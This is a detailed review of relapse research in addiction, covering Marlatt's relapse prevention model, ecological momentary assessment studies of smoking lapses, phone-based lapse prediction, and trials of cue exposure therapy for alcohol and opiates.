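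How people explain a lapse to themselves partly determines what happens next. Marlatt used the term "abstinence violation effect" for the guilt, self-blame and loss of perceived control that people may feel after breaking their own rule. A man who thinks "I have no willpower and never will" is blaming a flaw that he sees as permanent and as affecting everything he does. He feels ashamed, which another drink would relieve, and he sees little point in trying to stop. If he thinks instead "I should have left when the beer came out", he is blaming a mistake that he can avoid next time. Either way, the first drink is starting to take effect, which gives him another reason to continue.

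An experiment from 1973 supports the idea that beliefs affect what happens after a first drink. According to Marlatt and Witkiewitz, alcohol-dependent participants drank no more than social drinkers when they were given alcohol without knowing it, but drank more than social drinkers when they were given a placebo they believed was alcohol. This is hard to explain if the chemical effect of the first dose makes people lose control, as it may in rats after a priming injection. The experiment shows the influence of expectation, but guilt may have had nothing to do with it.

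Other researchers have found that people's reactions to a lapse predict relapse among drinkers, smokers, dieters and cannabis users. But these reactions are hard to measure in advance. When Curry, Marlatt and Gordon asked smokers in 1987 how they would explain an imaginary lapse, their answers did not match how they explained real ones.

The evidence on self-efficacy is weaker than its place in the model suggests. Hendershot and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 54 studies of smokers in which confidence measured before quitting had only a small association with later smoking (0.21 standard deviations). The association was medium-sized (0.47) when confidence was measured after the quit day, but some people had already smoked by then, and smoking lowers confidence. Overall, self-efficacy explained about 2% of the differences in outcome among people who had stopped.

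### The replication project

By the 1990s, clinicians were using Marlatt's categories widely, although researchers had done little to test them. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism therefore paid for the Relapse Replication and Extension Project, whose results appeared in 1996. Teams in Providence, Buffalo and Albuquerque recruited 563 people from inpatient and outpatient alcohol programmes and followed them every two months for a year. Almost all were dependent on alcohol, and 41% were women. (This is the project whose drinking data Zywiak and colleagues later reanalysed month by month.)

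Marlatt and his colleagues trained the coders, but the project's three lead investigators reported in *Looking forward and back to relapse* (1996) that coders found it difficult to agree on a relapse's exact type when they used all three levels of the system, despite extensive training and practice. Agreement was more reasonable with two levels, though it varied. Larimer and colleagues describe the most detailed level as only moderately reliable.

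The project also tested whether the type of relapse someone had before treatment predicted what happened afterwards. In *Predictive validity of Marlatt's relapse taxonomy versus a more general relapse code* (1996), which covers 300 patients from six treatment facilities, Marlatt's categories predicted neither how much patients drank nor how soon they relapsed. Weak evidence suggested that the categories sometimes predicted the type of the next relapse. A more general coding system was no better at predicting drinking, but it identified features that tended to recur, such as being alone, being with family, anxiety and depression.

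*Construct validation analyses on the Marlatt typology of relapse* (1996) tested, in 142 patients, several predictions about how the typology's categories should relate to other measures, and found support for only one.

A system for describing triggers doesn't have to predict how much someone will drink, but it should help to predict their next trigger. Its weakness at predicting triggers is therefore the more serious failure, since the lead investigators found only modest consistency in what preceded the same person's relapses.

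Larimer and colleagues, who include Marlatt, object that the project was not a good test of prediction because some of the pre-treatment "relapses" may have followed a short break from drinking that the person never meant to be permanent. This is a fair objection to the prediction results, but it doesn't explain why coders disagreed, since they were all reading the same accounts.

Other parts of Marlatt's work held up better. Negative emotion was again one of the two most common triggers. Marlatt and Witkiewitz say the other was social pressure, whereas the lead investigators say it was positive emotion around other people. These two triggers are easy to confuse when a patient describes drinking at a party, so the results again depend heavily on the coder.

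The project's best evidence for the causal model came from 122 outpatients in Albuquerque. In *What predicts relapse?* (1996), Miller and colleagues measured possible causes every two months and checked who relapsed later. Stressful life events did not predict relapse within six months. The best predictors were a lack of coping skills and a belief in the disease model of alcoholism. This fits Marlatt's view that a person's response to a situation matters more than the situation itself, although people who cope well may also have less severe addictions.

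The abstinence violation effect would predict the result for belief in the disease model, because a person who believes he has a permanent disease may see one drink as proof that he can't control it. The result doesn't show whether addiction is a disease. It also doesn't show that the belief causes relapse, since people may come to believe in the disease model because they have relapsed so often.

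The belief that a single drink means disaster might prevent some lapses, even if it makes the ones that happen worse. Suppose a clinic tells 100 patients this. Fifty lapse, and 80% of those relapse, which makes 40 relapses. If the clinic instead tells them that a lapse is a mistake they can correct, perhaps 60 lapse and 60% of those relapse, which makes 36. But if 70 lapsed after the gentler message, 42 would relapse at the same rate, and the warning would have been better. A study of people who have already lapsed can't show which message is better, because it leaves out those who never took the first drink.

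### The revised model

In 2004, Witkiewitz and Marlatt replaced the original sequence of steps with a model they called dynamic. It separates stable influences, such as family history, severity of dependence and general beliefs about alcohol, from those that can change within hours, such as mood, craving and momentary confidence. The stable influences help determine who is at risk, and the changing ones determine when that person lapses. The influences also affect one another. For example, drinking can worsen a person's mood, which can lead to more drinking.

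Hendershot and colleagues illustrate the model with a situation much like the one in the neighbour's kitchen. A man who is fairly committed to abstinence meets a neighbour who invites him in for a drink. He feels awkward, so his confidence drops slightly. He then thinks about how pleasant a drink would be and feels guilty about refusing. Each change is small, but together they may lead him to drink, even though he had never thought of his neighbour as a risk.

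Researchers have tested for such sudden changes with catastrophe models, in which a small change in a cause can make the outcome jump from one state to another. In two small samples, a catastrophe model accounted for 58% of the variation in drinking among former inpatients and 83% among outpatients, compared with 19% and 14% for linear models. In data from Project MATCH, a trial with more than 1,700 people in alcohol treatment, the catastrophe model accounted for 77% and the linear model for 2%.

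These differences probably exaggerate how much better the catastrophe models are at prediction. Many patients end up either abstinent or drinking heavily, and a linear model predicts something in between, which is wrong for almost everyone. A catastrophe model allows for both outcomes. If researchers compare each patient with whichever of the two is closer, the model will appear accurate even if it couldn't have predicted which one the patient would reach. A better test would be to predict new patients' drinking before it happens.

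Project MATCH also shows how easily researchers can find support for a failed prediction by using more complex models. The trial compared a skills-based treatment that included elements of relapse prevention with a motivational treatment and one based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. Its main analyses supported only one of 16 predictions about which patients would do best in which treatment. If the predictions were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would succeed by chance more than half the time. Witkiewitz and colleagues later used more flexible methods on two of the failed predictions and found support for both. For instance, frequent drinkers with little confidence did better with skills training than with the motivational treatment. This result is plausible, but a new trial should confirm it before clinics use it to choose treatments.

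In 2011, Hendershot and colleagues, including Witkiewitz and Marlatt themselves, described the dynamic model as a hypothetical framework that still needed testing. The model is probably closer to the truth than the original sequence, since mood, confidence and drinking affect one another. But it includes so many two-way influences that almost any relapse would fit it.

### What a patient does in therapy

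If the man entered relapse-prevention therapy after his lapse, he and the therapist would first look for his high-risk situations. He would describe earlier lapses, fill in a questionnaire about where he used to drink heavily, and rate how confident he was that he could now resist. He might also keep a diary of urges, noting where he was and how he felt.

The therapist would then look at what led up to each situation. Marlatt used the term "apparently irrelevant decisions" for choices that seem harmless but make drinking more likely, such as keeping a bottle in the house in case guests come. The man's decision to walk home past his neighbour's door at six o'clock might be another. The therapist might also ask him to sort his daily activities into things he wants to do and things he feels he should do, because someone whose day is all duties may feel he has earned a drink.

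Much of the therapy is practice. The man might rehearse turning down a beer while the therapist plays the neighbour, and work out what to do if the neighbour insists. He would clear his flat of alcohol, glasses and corkscrews. He would write down the immediate and later consequences of drinking and of staying sober, because people with an urge to drink tend to think only about the immediate pleasure. He might also learn "urge surfing", which means picturing the urge as a wave and watching it rise and fall without fighting it or giving in.

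The therapist also prepares him for another lapse. They may agree on a limit to how much he would drink and how soon he would call the therapist. He would carry a card with instructions to stop drinking, leave safely and make the call. Afterwards they would go over what had happened, treating it as a mistake to learn from. This preparation is meant to weaken the abstinence violation effect, and it differs more than any other part of the therapy from a simple instruction never to drink.

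### How well the therapy works

In 1978, Chaney, O'Leary and Marlatt published the first randomised trial. They assigned 40 problem drinkers in a veterans' hospital to skills training, a discussion group or the usual treatment. The men who learned skills later drank less, were drunk on fewer days and had shorter drinking periods.

Later trials had less clear results. Carroll reviewed 24 of them in 1996 and found that relapse prevention was consistently better than no treatment but about as good as other active treatments. Comparisons with discussion groups had mixed results. Some studies suggested that relapse prevention made relapses less severe, or that its advantage appeared only a year or more later, perhaps because skills take time to learn.

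In 1999, Irvin and colleagues combined 26 studies of relapse prevention with a total of 9,504 participants. The correlation between receiving the therapy and using less of the substance was 0.14. If half of all patients did well, a correlation of that size would mean that about 57% of those who received the therapy did well, compared with 43% of those who did not. The correlation with psychological and social functioning was much larger, at 0.48. The effects were largest soon after treatment, which contradicts the idea of a delayed benefit. They were also larger when patients took medication, and when the comparison group was on a waiting list instead of in another treatment.

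The reviews give a different picture for each substance:

| Substance | Results for relapse prevention or closely related therapy |
|---|---|
| Alcohol | Among the largest effects in Irvin's analysis |
| Several drugs together | Also among the largest effects in Irvin's analysis |
| Cocaine | Smaller effect in Irvin's analysis, from only three studies |
| Tobacco | Smaller effect in Irvin's analysis; no benefit from skills training in the Cochrane review as of 2009 |
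| Cannabis | Largest effect in a later analysis by Magill and Ray |

Carroll had found no such differences between drugs, and the cocaine result is based on too few studies to support a firm conclusion. Magill and Ray's analysis covered 53 trials of cognitive-behavioural therapy, most of it based on Marlatt's model. About 58% of treated patients did better than those in comparison groups; a figure of 50% would indicate no effect.

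The evidence for smokers is disputed. By 2009, the Cochrane review of smoking relapse, which combined trials under strict rules, had found no support for teaching skills to prevent relapse. Other researchers then reanalysed the same trials, grouping them by content and applying stricter follow-up rules, and found that self-help materials raised the odds of long-term abstinence by 52% (plausible range 15% to 101%). If 30% of smokers would have stayed abstinent anyway, that would raise the share to about 39%. But the result comes from three studies, and dividing trials into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely. Group counselling had a larger short-term effect, but in only two studies.

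Mindfulness-based relapse prevention combines Marlatt's methods with meditation. Patients learn to notice a craving without judging it or acting on it, much as in urge surfing. The first evidence came from prisoners who chose to take a ten-day meditation course and used fewer drugs after release than other prisoners. Those who chose the course may already have been more determined to change.

A randomised trial later compared an eight-week mindfulness course with the usual discussion and education groups. During treatment, the mindfulness group used alcohol or drugs on an average of 0.06 days, compared with 2.57 in the other group. Two months later, the figures were 2.08 and 5.43 days. Over four months of follow-up, craving also fell more in the mindfulness group, and low mood became less likely to trigger it. The trial supports the course as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of the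 meditation because the comparison group did not receive standard relapse-prevention therapy. In 2011, researchers at the University of Washington were running a larger trial that included a group receiving that therapy.

These results are hard to compare because the term "relapse prevention" covers so many treatments. One review of alcohol treatments ranked it 35th out of 46, even though many of the top ten included some of its methods, such as social skills training and self-monitoring.

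### Does the therapy need the taxonomy?

The coders' disagreements need not matter much in therapy. One coder might attribute the man's lapse to social pressure and another to negative emotion, but his therapist can address both by helping him practise refusing his neighbour's beer and find something to do on empty evenings.

A bigger problem is that a patient's relapses are only modestly consistent, yet therapists use past lapses to decide what the patient should prepare for. If the man's next lapse follows a quarrel with his sister, rehearsing a scene in the kitchen will have helped him only if the skill carries over. Teaching general skills and planning how to stop after one drink is safer, because neither depends on guessing the next trigger. The replication project's lead investigators proposed replacing the categories with questionnaires that measure each possible trigger on a scale,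 which would at least let a therapist record several at once.

It is also unclear whether the therapy works the way Marlatt proposed. Litt and colleagues compared coping-skills training with a therapy that focused on relationships and taught no coping skills. Patients in both groups drank less and coped better, and those who coped better after treatment drank less. But the skills training improved coping no more than the other therapy did. A review by Morgenstern and Longabaugh found that better coping did not explain the benefits of cognitive-behavioural treatment. Attempts to change what people expect from alcohol have rarely led them to drink less.

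Some evidence points the other way. In COMBINE, a large alcohol trial, patients who practiced refusing drinks in therapy did better than those who did not, and increased confidence seemed to explain much of the difference. Both groups had the same general treatment, but they may have differed in other ways that affected who received the practice.

Relapse prevention seems to help some people, especially drinkers, compared with no treatment. But other active treatments help about as much without using Marlatt's categories, so the benefit is not evidence that the categories are right. For the man, the most useful part may be the card in his wallet, with instructions for what to do after the first beer, whatever led him to drink it.

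## Recording smoking lapses as they happen

When the man describes his two beers to a therapist, he already knows how the evening ended. He will look for a cause, and he can easily blame the terrible week, even if he got through other bad weeks without drinking. If he has since gone back to heavy drinking, he may also remember the first beer as a worse defeat than it felt at the time.

Kirchner (2008), in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, argues that this problem weakens most research on the abstinence violation effect, the guilt and loss of confidence that may follow a lapse. In several studies, smokers who had already relapsed blamed themselves for their first cigarette and remembered feeling guilty or less confident. Marlatt's theory predicts such answers, but people would also give them if they inferred from their relapse that they must have been weak.

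People misremember simpler things too. When researchers asked 232 smokers how much they smoked, the answers were multiples of ten about six times as often as expected. The same smokers' electronic diaries showed no such rounding.

### Why researchers also need random reports

In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people make repeated short reports on a phone or handheld computer during daily life, instead of recalling events later. Smokers trying to quit report each lapse, and each strong temptation they resist, as soon as they can. The device also prompts them at random moments to report their mood, craving and location.

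The random reports supply the comparison with ordinary moments that Marlatt's interviews lacked. Suppose a group of smokers reports 100 lapses, 60 of them near other people who were smoking. These are three possible results from 1,000 random reports:

| Random reports near other smokers | Random reports elsewhere | Odds of company at a lapse ÷ odds at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 1.5 ÷ 0.25 = 6 |
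| 600 | 400 | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.4 |

The lapse reports are identical in all three rows. In the first row, a lapse is six times as likely at any given moment near other smokers as elsewhere. In the second, it is equally likely in both settings, and in the third, it is less likely near other smokers.

Comparing lapses with resisted temptations shows whether being near other smokers made a temptation harder to resist. If the group also resisted 300 temptations, and 180 of those (again 60%) happened near other smokers, company would not have made a temptation harder to resist. It could still have made temptations more common, as it would have in the first row.

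### What precedes a lapse

Researchers made both comparisons in 130 intermittent smokers who had quit while taking a placebo. Over periods of up to six weeks, the smokers recorded 976 temptations, 147 of which ended in a lapse, and answered 11,446 random prompts. Compared with random moments, temptations more often involved other people smoking, places with lax smoking rules, and alcohol. Their mood was also worse. But their craving was no stronger in the temptations that ended in a lapse than in those they resisted.

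Craving may still make a lapse more likely. People report a temptation only when they strongly want to smoke, so the comparison leaves out the moments when craving was weak and a lapse was unlikely.

Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, reviewed 61 EMA studies of people trying to quit and could combine results from 19. They compared each smoker's riskier moments with the same person's other moments, so stable differences such as severity of addiction can't explain the results:

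| What smokers reported | Studies or results combined | Odds ratio for a lapse (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cues, such as other smokers or available cigarettes | 12 | 4.53 (2.02–10.16) |
| Craving | 10 | 1.71 (1.34–2.18) |
| Negative feelings | 16 | 1.10 (0.98–1.24) |

The result for negative feelings is surprising, since they were the most common trigger in Marlatt's interviews. The units may explain part of the contrast. A cue is usually present or absent, while people rate their mood on a scale, and an odds ratio of 1.10 for each point would become 1.61 over five points. Perski and colleagues also left out studies that recruited people because of an illness such as depression, for whom mood may matter more, and they rated the evidence as low quality. Still, a smoker planning his first week would probably do better to avoid cigarettes and other smokers than to focus on staying calm.

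### Bad weeks and bad afternoons

An average across studies could also hide an effect of mood. Shiffman and Waters (2004), in *Negative Affect and Smoking Lapses*, followed 215 smokers to find out whether mood worsens over the days before a lapse or only shortly before it. The smokers reported good and bad events each day, filled in a stress questionnaire and rated their mood several times a day. Changes in stress or mood from one day to the next did not predict a lapse on the following day.

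On the day of a lapse, smokers' mood was getting worse hours before they smoked, but only when they later attributed the lapse to stress or a bad mood. They had recorded the bad mood before smoking, so they were not inventing it afterwards.

The smokers could still have been wrong about the effect of mood. If everyone's mood worsened on one afternoon in four and this had no influence on smoking, a quarter of lapses would still follow a worsening mood by chance. Smokers would blame mood for those lapses and something else for the rest, so sorting the lapses by stated cause would produce the pattern that Shiffman and Waters found. To show that mood matters, researchers would need to find that it worsens more often before lapses of all kinds than during similar hours without a lapse.

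The finding about whole days doesn't have this weakness, and it is consistent with Miller's failure to predict drinkers' relapses from stressful life events. If the man's terrible week contributed to his lapse, it may have done so mainly by affecting how he felt that evening.

### Does self-blame lead to more smoking?

In *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* (1997), Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues had 105 people record their reactions on palmtop computers within minutes of a first smoking lapse. They also collected reports of temptations from these people and from 35 others who stayed abstinent. After lapses, people's mood was worse and their confidence lower, and they felt guilty and discouraged.

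These reactions did not predict who would relapse. Kirchner describes a 1996 study in which Shiffman and colleagues used EMA to follow smokers from their first lapse to a second, and then to relapse. Those who felt like giving up after the first lapse reached the second sooner, but guilt, self-blame and low confidence did not predict relapse. The circumstances of the lapse were better predictors. Smokers relapsed faster if stress or mood, good or bad, had triggered the lapse, and more slowly if they had lapsed while drinking alcohol or eating, perhaps because it is easier to leave a social setting than to change a mood.

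Most smokers lapse several times before they relapse, so studying only the first lapse may be a mistake. Kirchner studied reactions to every lapse, using records from 203 smokers in a trial of nicotine patches. A lapse was any smoking after at least 24 hours of abstinence, even a single puff, and relapse meant at least five cigarettes a day for three days in a row. After each lapse, the smokers used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate their confidence, guilt and general mood, and to answer "Was the slip your fault?"

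Reactions to the first lapse were again unrelated to eventual relapse, but some reactions predicted how soon the next lapse came. A hazard ratio below 1 means that it came more slowly:

| Reaction | Hazard ratio for the next lapse (95% interval) | Direction Marlatt's theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More confidence after the first lapse | 0.93 (0.89–0.97) | Slower |
| More confidence after a later lapse | 0.95 (0.92–0.99) | Slower |
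| More self-blame after a later lapse | 0.99 (0.98–0.99) | Faster |
| Guilt increasing from lapse to lapse | 0.96 (0.92–0.99) | Faster |
| Mood worsening from lapse to lapse | 1.05 (1.00–1.09) | Faster |

Smokers who blamed themselves more or felt guiltier after a lapse tended to take longer to lapse again, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the effect of self-blame is tiny. If the hazard ratio applies to each point on the scale, smokers who fully blamed themselves would have a hazard of lapsing again only about 10% lower than those who didn't blame themselves at all.

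The question about fault also doesn't distinguish smokers who blamed a permanent flaw from those who blamed an avoidable mistake. If most of Kirchner's smokers blamed a mistake, the result fits Marlatt's theory better than it seems. But the result gives therapists no reason to talk patients out of taking responsibility for a lapse.

There is more evidence for the role of confidence. Hendershot and colleagues report that smokers' confidence was lower on the day before a lapse, and that low confidence in the days afterwards predicted relapse. However, a smoker's confidence may partly be a prediction of whether he will smoke. If he knows there is an open packet of cigarettes in the kitchen, he has good reason to doubt himself, and the packet may be what makes him smoke.

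A lapse can also lead to more smoking regardless of what the person thinks about it. In one experiment, abstinent smokers who were made to lapse returned to daily smoking at about twice the rate of those who were not (hazard ratio 2.12, plausible range 1.03 to 4.35), even though they had little reason to blame themselves for smoking that the experiment required. Bursts of craving explained part of the difference.

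### Predicting lapses from phone data

If lapses follow recognisable conditions, a phone might detect those conditions and offer help in time. Perski, Kale and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments*, tested how well a computer model could predict lapses among 38 smokers in London. For the first ten days after quitting, the smokers received 16 hourly prompts a day about craving, mood, company, place and access to cigarettes. They also wore a Fitbit that recorded steps and heart rate. Of their 6,124 reports, 6.9% included a lapse.

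The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen lapse than to a randomly chosen report without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| What the researchers tested | AUC from phone reports | AUC with Fitbit data added |
|---|---|---|
| New reports from a group the model had already learned from | 0.899 | 0.952 |
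| People the model had never seen, median | 0.639 | 0.745 |
| People the model had never seen, range | 0.524–0.994 | 0.494–0.979 |
| A separate model for each person, median | 0.855 (15 of 38 people) | 0.983 (11 of 30 people) |

The model was excellent at predicting lapses in people whose data it was trained on, but mediocre with a typical new person. One likely reason is that it had partly learned which people lapse more often, as well as when they lapse. Suppose half of a group smokes in 12% of hours and the other half in 2%. A model that could identify only which half a report came from would have an AUC of 0.69 across the whole group, but would do no better than chance at predicting when any single smoker would smoke.

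Training a separate model for each person avoids this problem, but most participants had too little data for that. Such a model also needs data on a person's earlier lapses, so it cannot predict the first one.

Leppin, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses*, reanalysed phone reports from 37 people to find a prediction model that would be less tiring to use. Across the versions they tried, the median AUC for lapses was 0.659, and in a quarter of cases it was 0.514 or lower. Asking fewer questions made almost no difference. The AUC also didn't fall consistently with fewer prompts. It was 0.661 with 16 a day, 0.613 with four and 0.704 with three. Including 30% of a person's own reports in training raised the AUC only from 0.655 to 0.694. Leppin and colleagues concluded that such a model probably isn't enough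 by itself and might work better alongside simple rules.

At an AUC of about 0.64, a model might catch 60% of lapses while also sending warnings in 40% of lapse-free hours. In 1,000 hours with 69 lapses, it would send roughly 41 correct warnings and 372 false ones. About one warning in ten would precede a lapse, compared with one in 14 if the phone sent warnings at random.

Phone support can still help people quit. *Personalizing ecological momentary intervention for substance use disorders through data-driven decision rules*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 209 smokers in which location-triggered text messages increased abstinence at six months compared with usual care. In another trial, 454 smokers on low incomes all received nicotine replacement. Those whose phone messages were matched to their current risk and triggers were more often abstinent after 26 weeks than those with a standard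 app. Both trials tested a whole package, so the messages may have helped because of their content rather than their timing.

### Missed prompts and unreported lapses

Kirchner's smokers answered about 92% of random prompts within two minutes, which is very good. But missed prompts can still bias the results if people miss more of them in some places than in others. In the second row of the invented example, 600 of 1,000 random reports came from near other smokers, and being near them made no difference to the odds of a lapse. If people had ignored half of the random prompts they received near other smokers, only 300 of those 600 reports would remain. The odds ratio would then rise from 1 to 2, and other smokers would look like a risk only because people answered fewer prompts around them.

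Compliance can also be lower than in Kirchner's study. In the London study, eight of the 46 participants answered 60% of prompts or fewer, despite being offered up to £100 for taking part, and the researchers excluded them. A model that works for the other participants may fail for people who answer few prompts.

Unreported lapses are harder to detect, because only the smoker knows when a report was due. Kirchner's device prompted smokers every evening to report any smoking they hadn't recorded, and staff tested their breath for carbon monoxide at least weekly. The evening report could add a lapse to the count but couldn't capture the smoker's mood at the time of the lapse, and a breath test is unlikely to detect a single cigarette from several days earlier. *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse* left out 54 of 146 participants because their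 first lapse couldn't be timed or the evidence of their abstinence was inconsistent.

Even a complete record would not prove what caused a lapse. Some of the associations in the 2023 review came from smokers reporting the trigger and the lapse at the same time, so a bad mood could have followed the cigarette. Asking about the trigger before the lapse helps, but a smoker who has already decided to smoke may join colleagues who are smoking. His diary would show company and then a lapse, although he made the decision before both.

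Experiments can at least test whether the timing of help matters. By 2024, researchers had begun trials that repeatedly randomise the support a smoker's phone delivers during a quit attempt. If the same message prevents more lapses when the model predicts a high risk than at other times, the predictions are useful, whatever causes the risk.

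## Cue exposure therapy and its clinical results

In the smoking diaries, lapses were much more likely when other smokers or available cigarettes were nearby. A patient can avoid some cues, but the man from the clinic will keep passing bars and shelves of beer. Cue exposure therapy tries to make such cues less powerful by presenting them repeatedly while the patient doesn't use the drug. The reasoning has four steps:

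1. Cues that have regularly accompanied a drug come to provoke craving.
2. Craving makes people more likely to use the drug.
3. If people meet the cues repeatedly without the drug, the craving fades through extinction.
4. They should then crave less when they meet the cues in daily life, and so be less likely to relapse.

In treatment, the man would sit in front of a beer without drinking it, an experience that six weeks without alcohol did not give him. Martin, LaRowe and Malcolm (2010), in *Progress in Cue Exposure Therapy for the Treatment of Addictive Disorders*, note that exposure is an effective treatment for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder. But addiction differs from a phobia after treatment ends, because beer still has its old effect on anyone who drinks it, while someone who has lost a fear of spiders will keep finding that they do no harm.

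### What happens in a session

Dawe and colleagues (2002) treated people who wanted to drink less. At the start of each session, participants had some of their preferred drink. They then looked at another drink, held it, and finally smelled it. They rated their urge to drink every four minutes and moved on only when the rating was within 10% of its starting level. The researchers served each drink in its usual glass, and participants practised between sessions in everyday places.

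Bernaldo de Quirós Aragón and colleagues first exposed opiate users to tinfoil, lighters and a bag of drugs. The patients later acted out their drug-taking rituals and visited areas where people used drugs.

Some therapists also teach coping skills while the cue is present. A patient might hold a drink and think through the consequences of drinking it. This changes the aim slightly, because the patient can succeed by handling the urge better even if it doesn't fade.

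### Results in drinkers and heroin users

Drummond and Glautier reported an early success with cue exposure therapy in 1994. As Mellentin, Skøt and colleagues (2017) describe the study in *Cue exposure therapy for the treatment of alcohol use disorders*, 20 inpatients with alcohol problems received cue exposure and 15 learned relaxation, with patients assigned in sequence rather than at random. Over six months, the cue exposure group took longer to relapse, by 0.68 standard deviations, though the plausible range runs from a large benefit (1.40) to a very slight disadvantage (0.04).

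The largest trial with heroin users had a much worse result. Marissen, Franken and colleagues (2007), in *Cue exposure therapy for the treatment of opiate addiction*, randomly assigned 127 abstinent inpatients in the Netherlands to cue exposure or to a placebo therapy that taught relaxation and managing emotions. Both groups had nine one-hour sessions over three weeks. Three months later, the results were:

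| | Cue exposure (65 patients) | Placebo therapy (62 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 50.8% | 22.6% |
| Relapsed, by their own report | 40.0% | 12.9% |

These percentages correspond to 26 relapses after cue exposure and eight after placebo therapy, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Exposure may have triggered craving that led patients to leave the drug-free community, and once outside they could get heroin. But only ten of the 65 failed to complete the sessions, so discomfort during the sessions can't explain most of the dropout. Marissen and colleagues advise caution in using the treatment with such patients.

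Martin and colleagues also describe three trials with drinkers:

| Trial | Participants | Comparison treatment | Result of cue exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawe (2002) | 100 people who wanted to control their drinking | Training in controlled drinking | No meaningful difference in drinking after eight months |
| Kavanagh (2006) | 165 people who drank when they felt low | Cognitive-behavioural therapy alone | No added benefit, and more dropout |
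| Loeber (2006) | 63 inpatients | Cognitive-behavioural therapy | Similar drinking over six months |

In Kavanagh's trial, 26% of participants dropped out of cognitive-behavioural therapy alone, 40% dropped out when cue exposure was added, and 54% dropped out when they also had to recall bad experiences before the exposure. In Loeber's study, the more severely dependent patients did better four to six months later if they had received cue exposure, but such subgroup results need to be confirmed in a new trial.

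Conklin and Tiffany (2002) reviewed 18 treatment studies and also found "no consistent evidence for the efficacy of cue-exposure treatment as currently implemented". Results were better for alcohol than for other drugs, which led Mellentin and colleagues to analyse alcohol separately. They found seven trials with 447 participants.

Six months after treatment, people who had received cue exposure drank on slightly fewer days than the comparison groups (0.21 standard deviations fewer, plausible range 0.48 fewer to 0.06 more) and had slightly fewer drinks per day (0.16 standard deviations fewer, plausible range 0.52 fewer to 0.19 more). Both results are compatible with no difference. The comparison groups also received some form of treatment or regular contact, so these results don't show whether cue exposure works better than no treatment. All seven trials had a high risk of bias, and Mellentin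 and colleagues grade the evidence as "low" in their abstract and "very low" in their main text.

Cue exposure may work better when combined with coping skills. In two trials of the combination, participants had 0.50 standard deviations fewer drinks per day than the comparison group. In four trials that compared cue exposure with cognitive-behavioural therapy, the difference was 0.01 standard deviations. But the first two trials used weaker comparisons, such as relaxation or daily contact with staff, so the coping skills may not explain the better result.

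*Digital interventions for alcohol use and alcohol use disorders* describes an Indian study of 85 patients by Nattala and colleagues (2018). Patients who watched videos about coping with alcohol cues in addition to the usual treatment had their first drink after 51 days on average, compared with 20 days for those who received only the usual treatment. The study was not fully randomised, and the videos taught coping as well as presenting cues.

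### Does extinction in the clinic carry over to home?

Renewal is an obvious explanation for the weak results. Patients learn to drink at home and in bars, go through extinction in a therapy room, and then go home, much like the rats that stopped pressing in one chamber and started again in another.

Collins and Brandon (2002) tested this with 78 social drinkers, who looked at, held and sniffed a beer seven to ten times for about three minutes each. Urges returned in people who were then tested in a different room, but not in those tested in the same room. The researchers had used a brightly coloured clipboard and pencil during the exposure, and urges returned less when these were present at the test as a reminder.

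Thewissen and colleagues found renewal in 33 smokers, using coloured trays to signal whether they could smoke. Stasiewicz and colleagues found none in 143 alcohol-dependent outpatients, with or without a reminder, so they could not test whether reminders help. MacKillop and Lisman expected exposure in three rooms to protect 73 heavy drinkers better than exposure in one. But the one-room group showed no renewal and responded least to alcohol cues at the end.

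These experiments are a limited test of what happens at home. Participants moved between two research rooms where they had never learned to drink, which is a much smaller change than going from a clinic to a neighbour's kitchen where they used to drink. A better test would randomly assign patients to exposure in a clinic or in their old drinking places, then record their drinking for several months. Mellentin and colleagues knew of no alcohol study that had measured drinking after exposure in such places.

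Patients in the Spanish opiate study visited drug-using areas. By six months, three of the 12 patients who received cue exposure had relapsed to heroin, compared with six of the 12 in ordinary treatment. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the cue exposure group also had 14 more hours of treatment.

Spontaneous recovery could undo the treatment even if the patient stays in the same setting. Lay and Khoo describe a theory in which extinction learning decays faster than the original learning, so the response recovers more as time passes. Researchers could test whether this happens in patients by measuring cue-triggered craving at intervals after treatment and randomly assigning some patients to top-up sessions.

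Mellentin and colleagues found that cue exposure therapy had no effect at three months and small effects at six and 12 months. If spontaneous recovery were the main problem, the benefit should have been largest soon after treatment. However, the results at each point came from different sets of trials, and only one trial lasted 12 months.

### More cues, more practice and the first drink

Treatment may also leave out the cues that matter most. *Effects of virtual reality-based cue exposure therapy on craving and physiological responses* notes that most clinical treatments present only one or two cues at a time. A bottle on a clinic desk doesn't recreate the neighbour, the kitchen or the bad week that can accompany drinking at home. Researchers could test whether this matters by comparing one standard cue with many personal ones over equal hours of treatment. Marissen's sessions used highly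 individual cues and still had poor results, so personal cues are probably not enough by themselves.

Virtual reality can present a whole bar or party. Lee and colleagues found in 2003 that a virtual smoking environment raised craving in smokers more than pictures did. It is less clear that repeated visits reduce craving:

- In 2004, smokers' craving did not fall significantly over six sessions.
- In 2007, eight members of Alcoholics Anonymous had weaker urges after eight sessions, but the fall was significant only when the researchers excluded three people who were abstaining.
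- In 2009, eight young smokers showed less response to smoking pictures in two brain areas after six sessions, but reported no significant fall in craving.

None of these three studies had a control group. Brobbin and colleagues found that only three of 235 studies on cocaine cues used virtual reality.

Patients may get too little exposure. Those in Mellentin's seven trials had between six and 16 sessions, whereas someone who has drunk four beers a day for ten years has had more than 14,000 beers. Therapists may also stop too early if they move on as soon as the urge returns to its starting level. Pavlov's dogs took longer to recover the reflex when he kept presenting the signal without food after the reflex had disappeared. A trial could randomly assign patients to eight or 40 sessions and compare their drinking a year later.

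Outpatients can also drink between sessions and relearn the connection between cues and drinking. But inpatients, who had little access to drugs, did not do consistently better in the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed.

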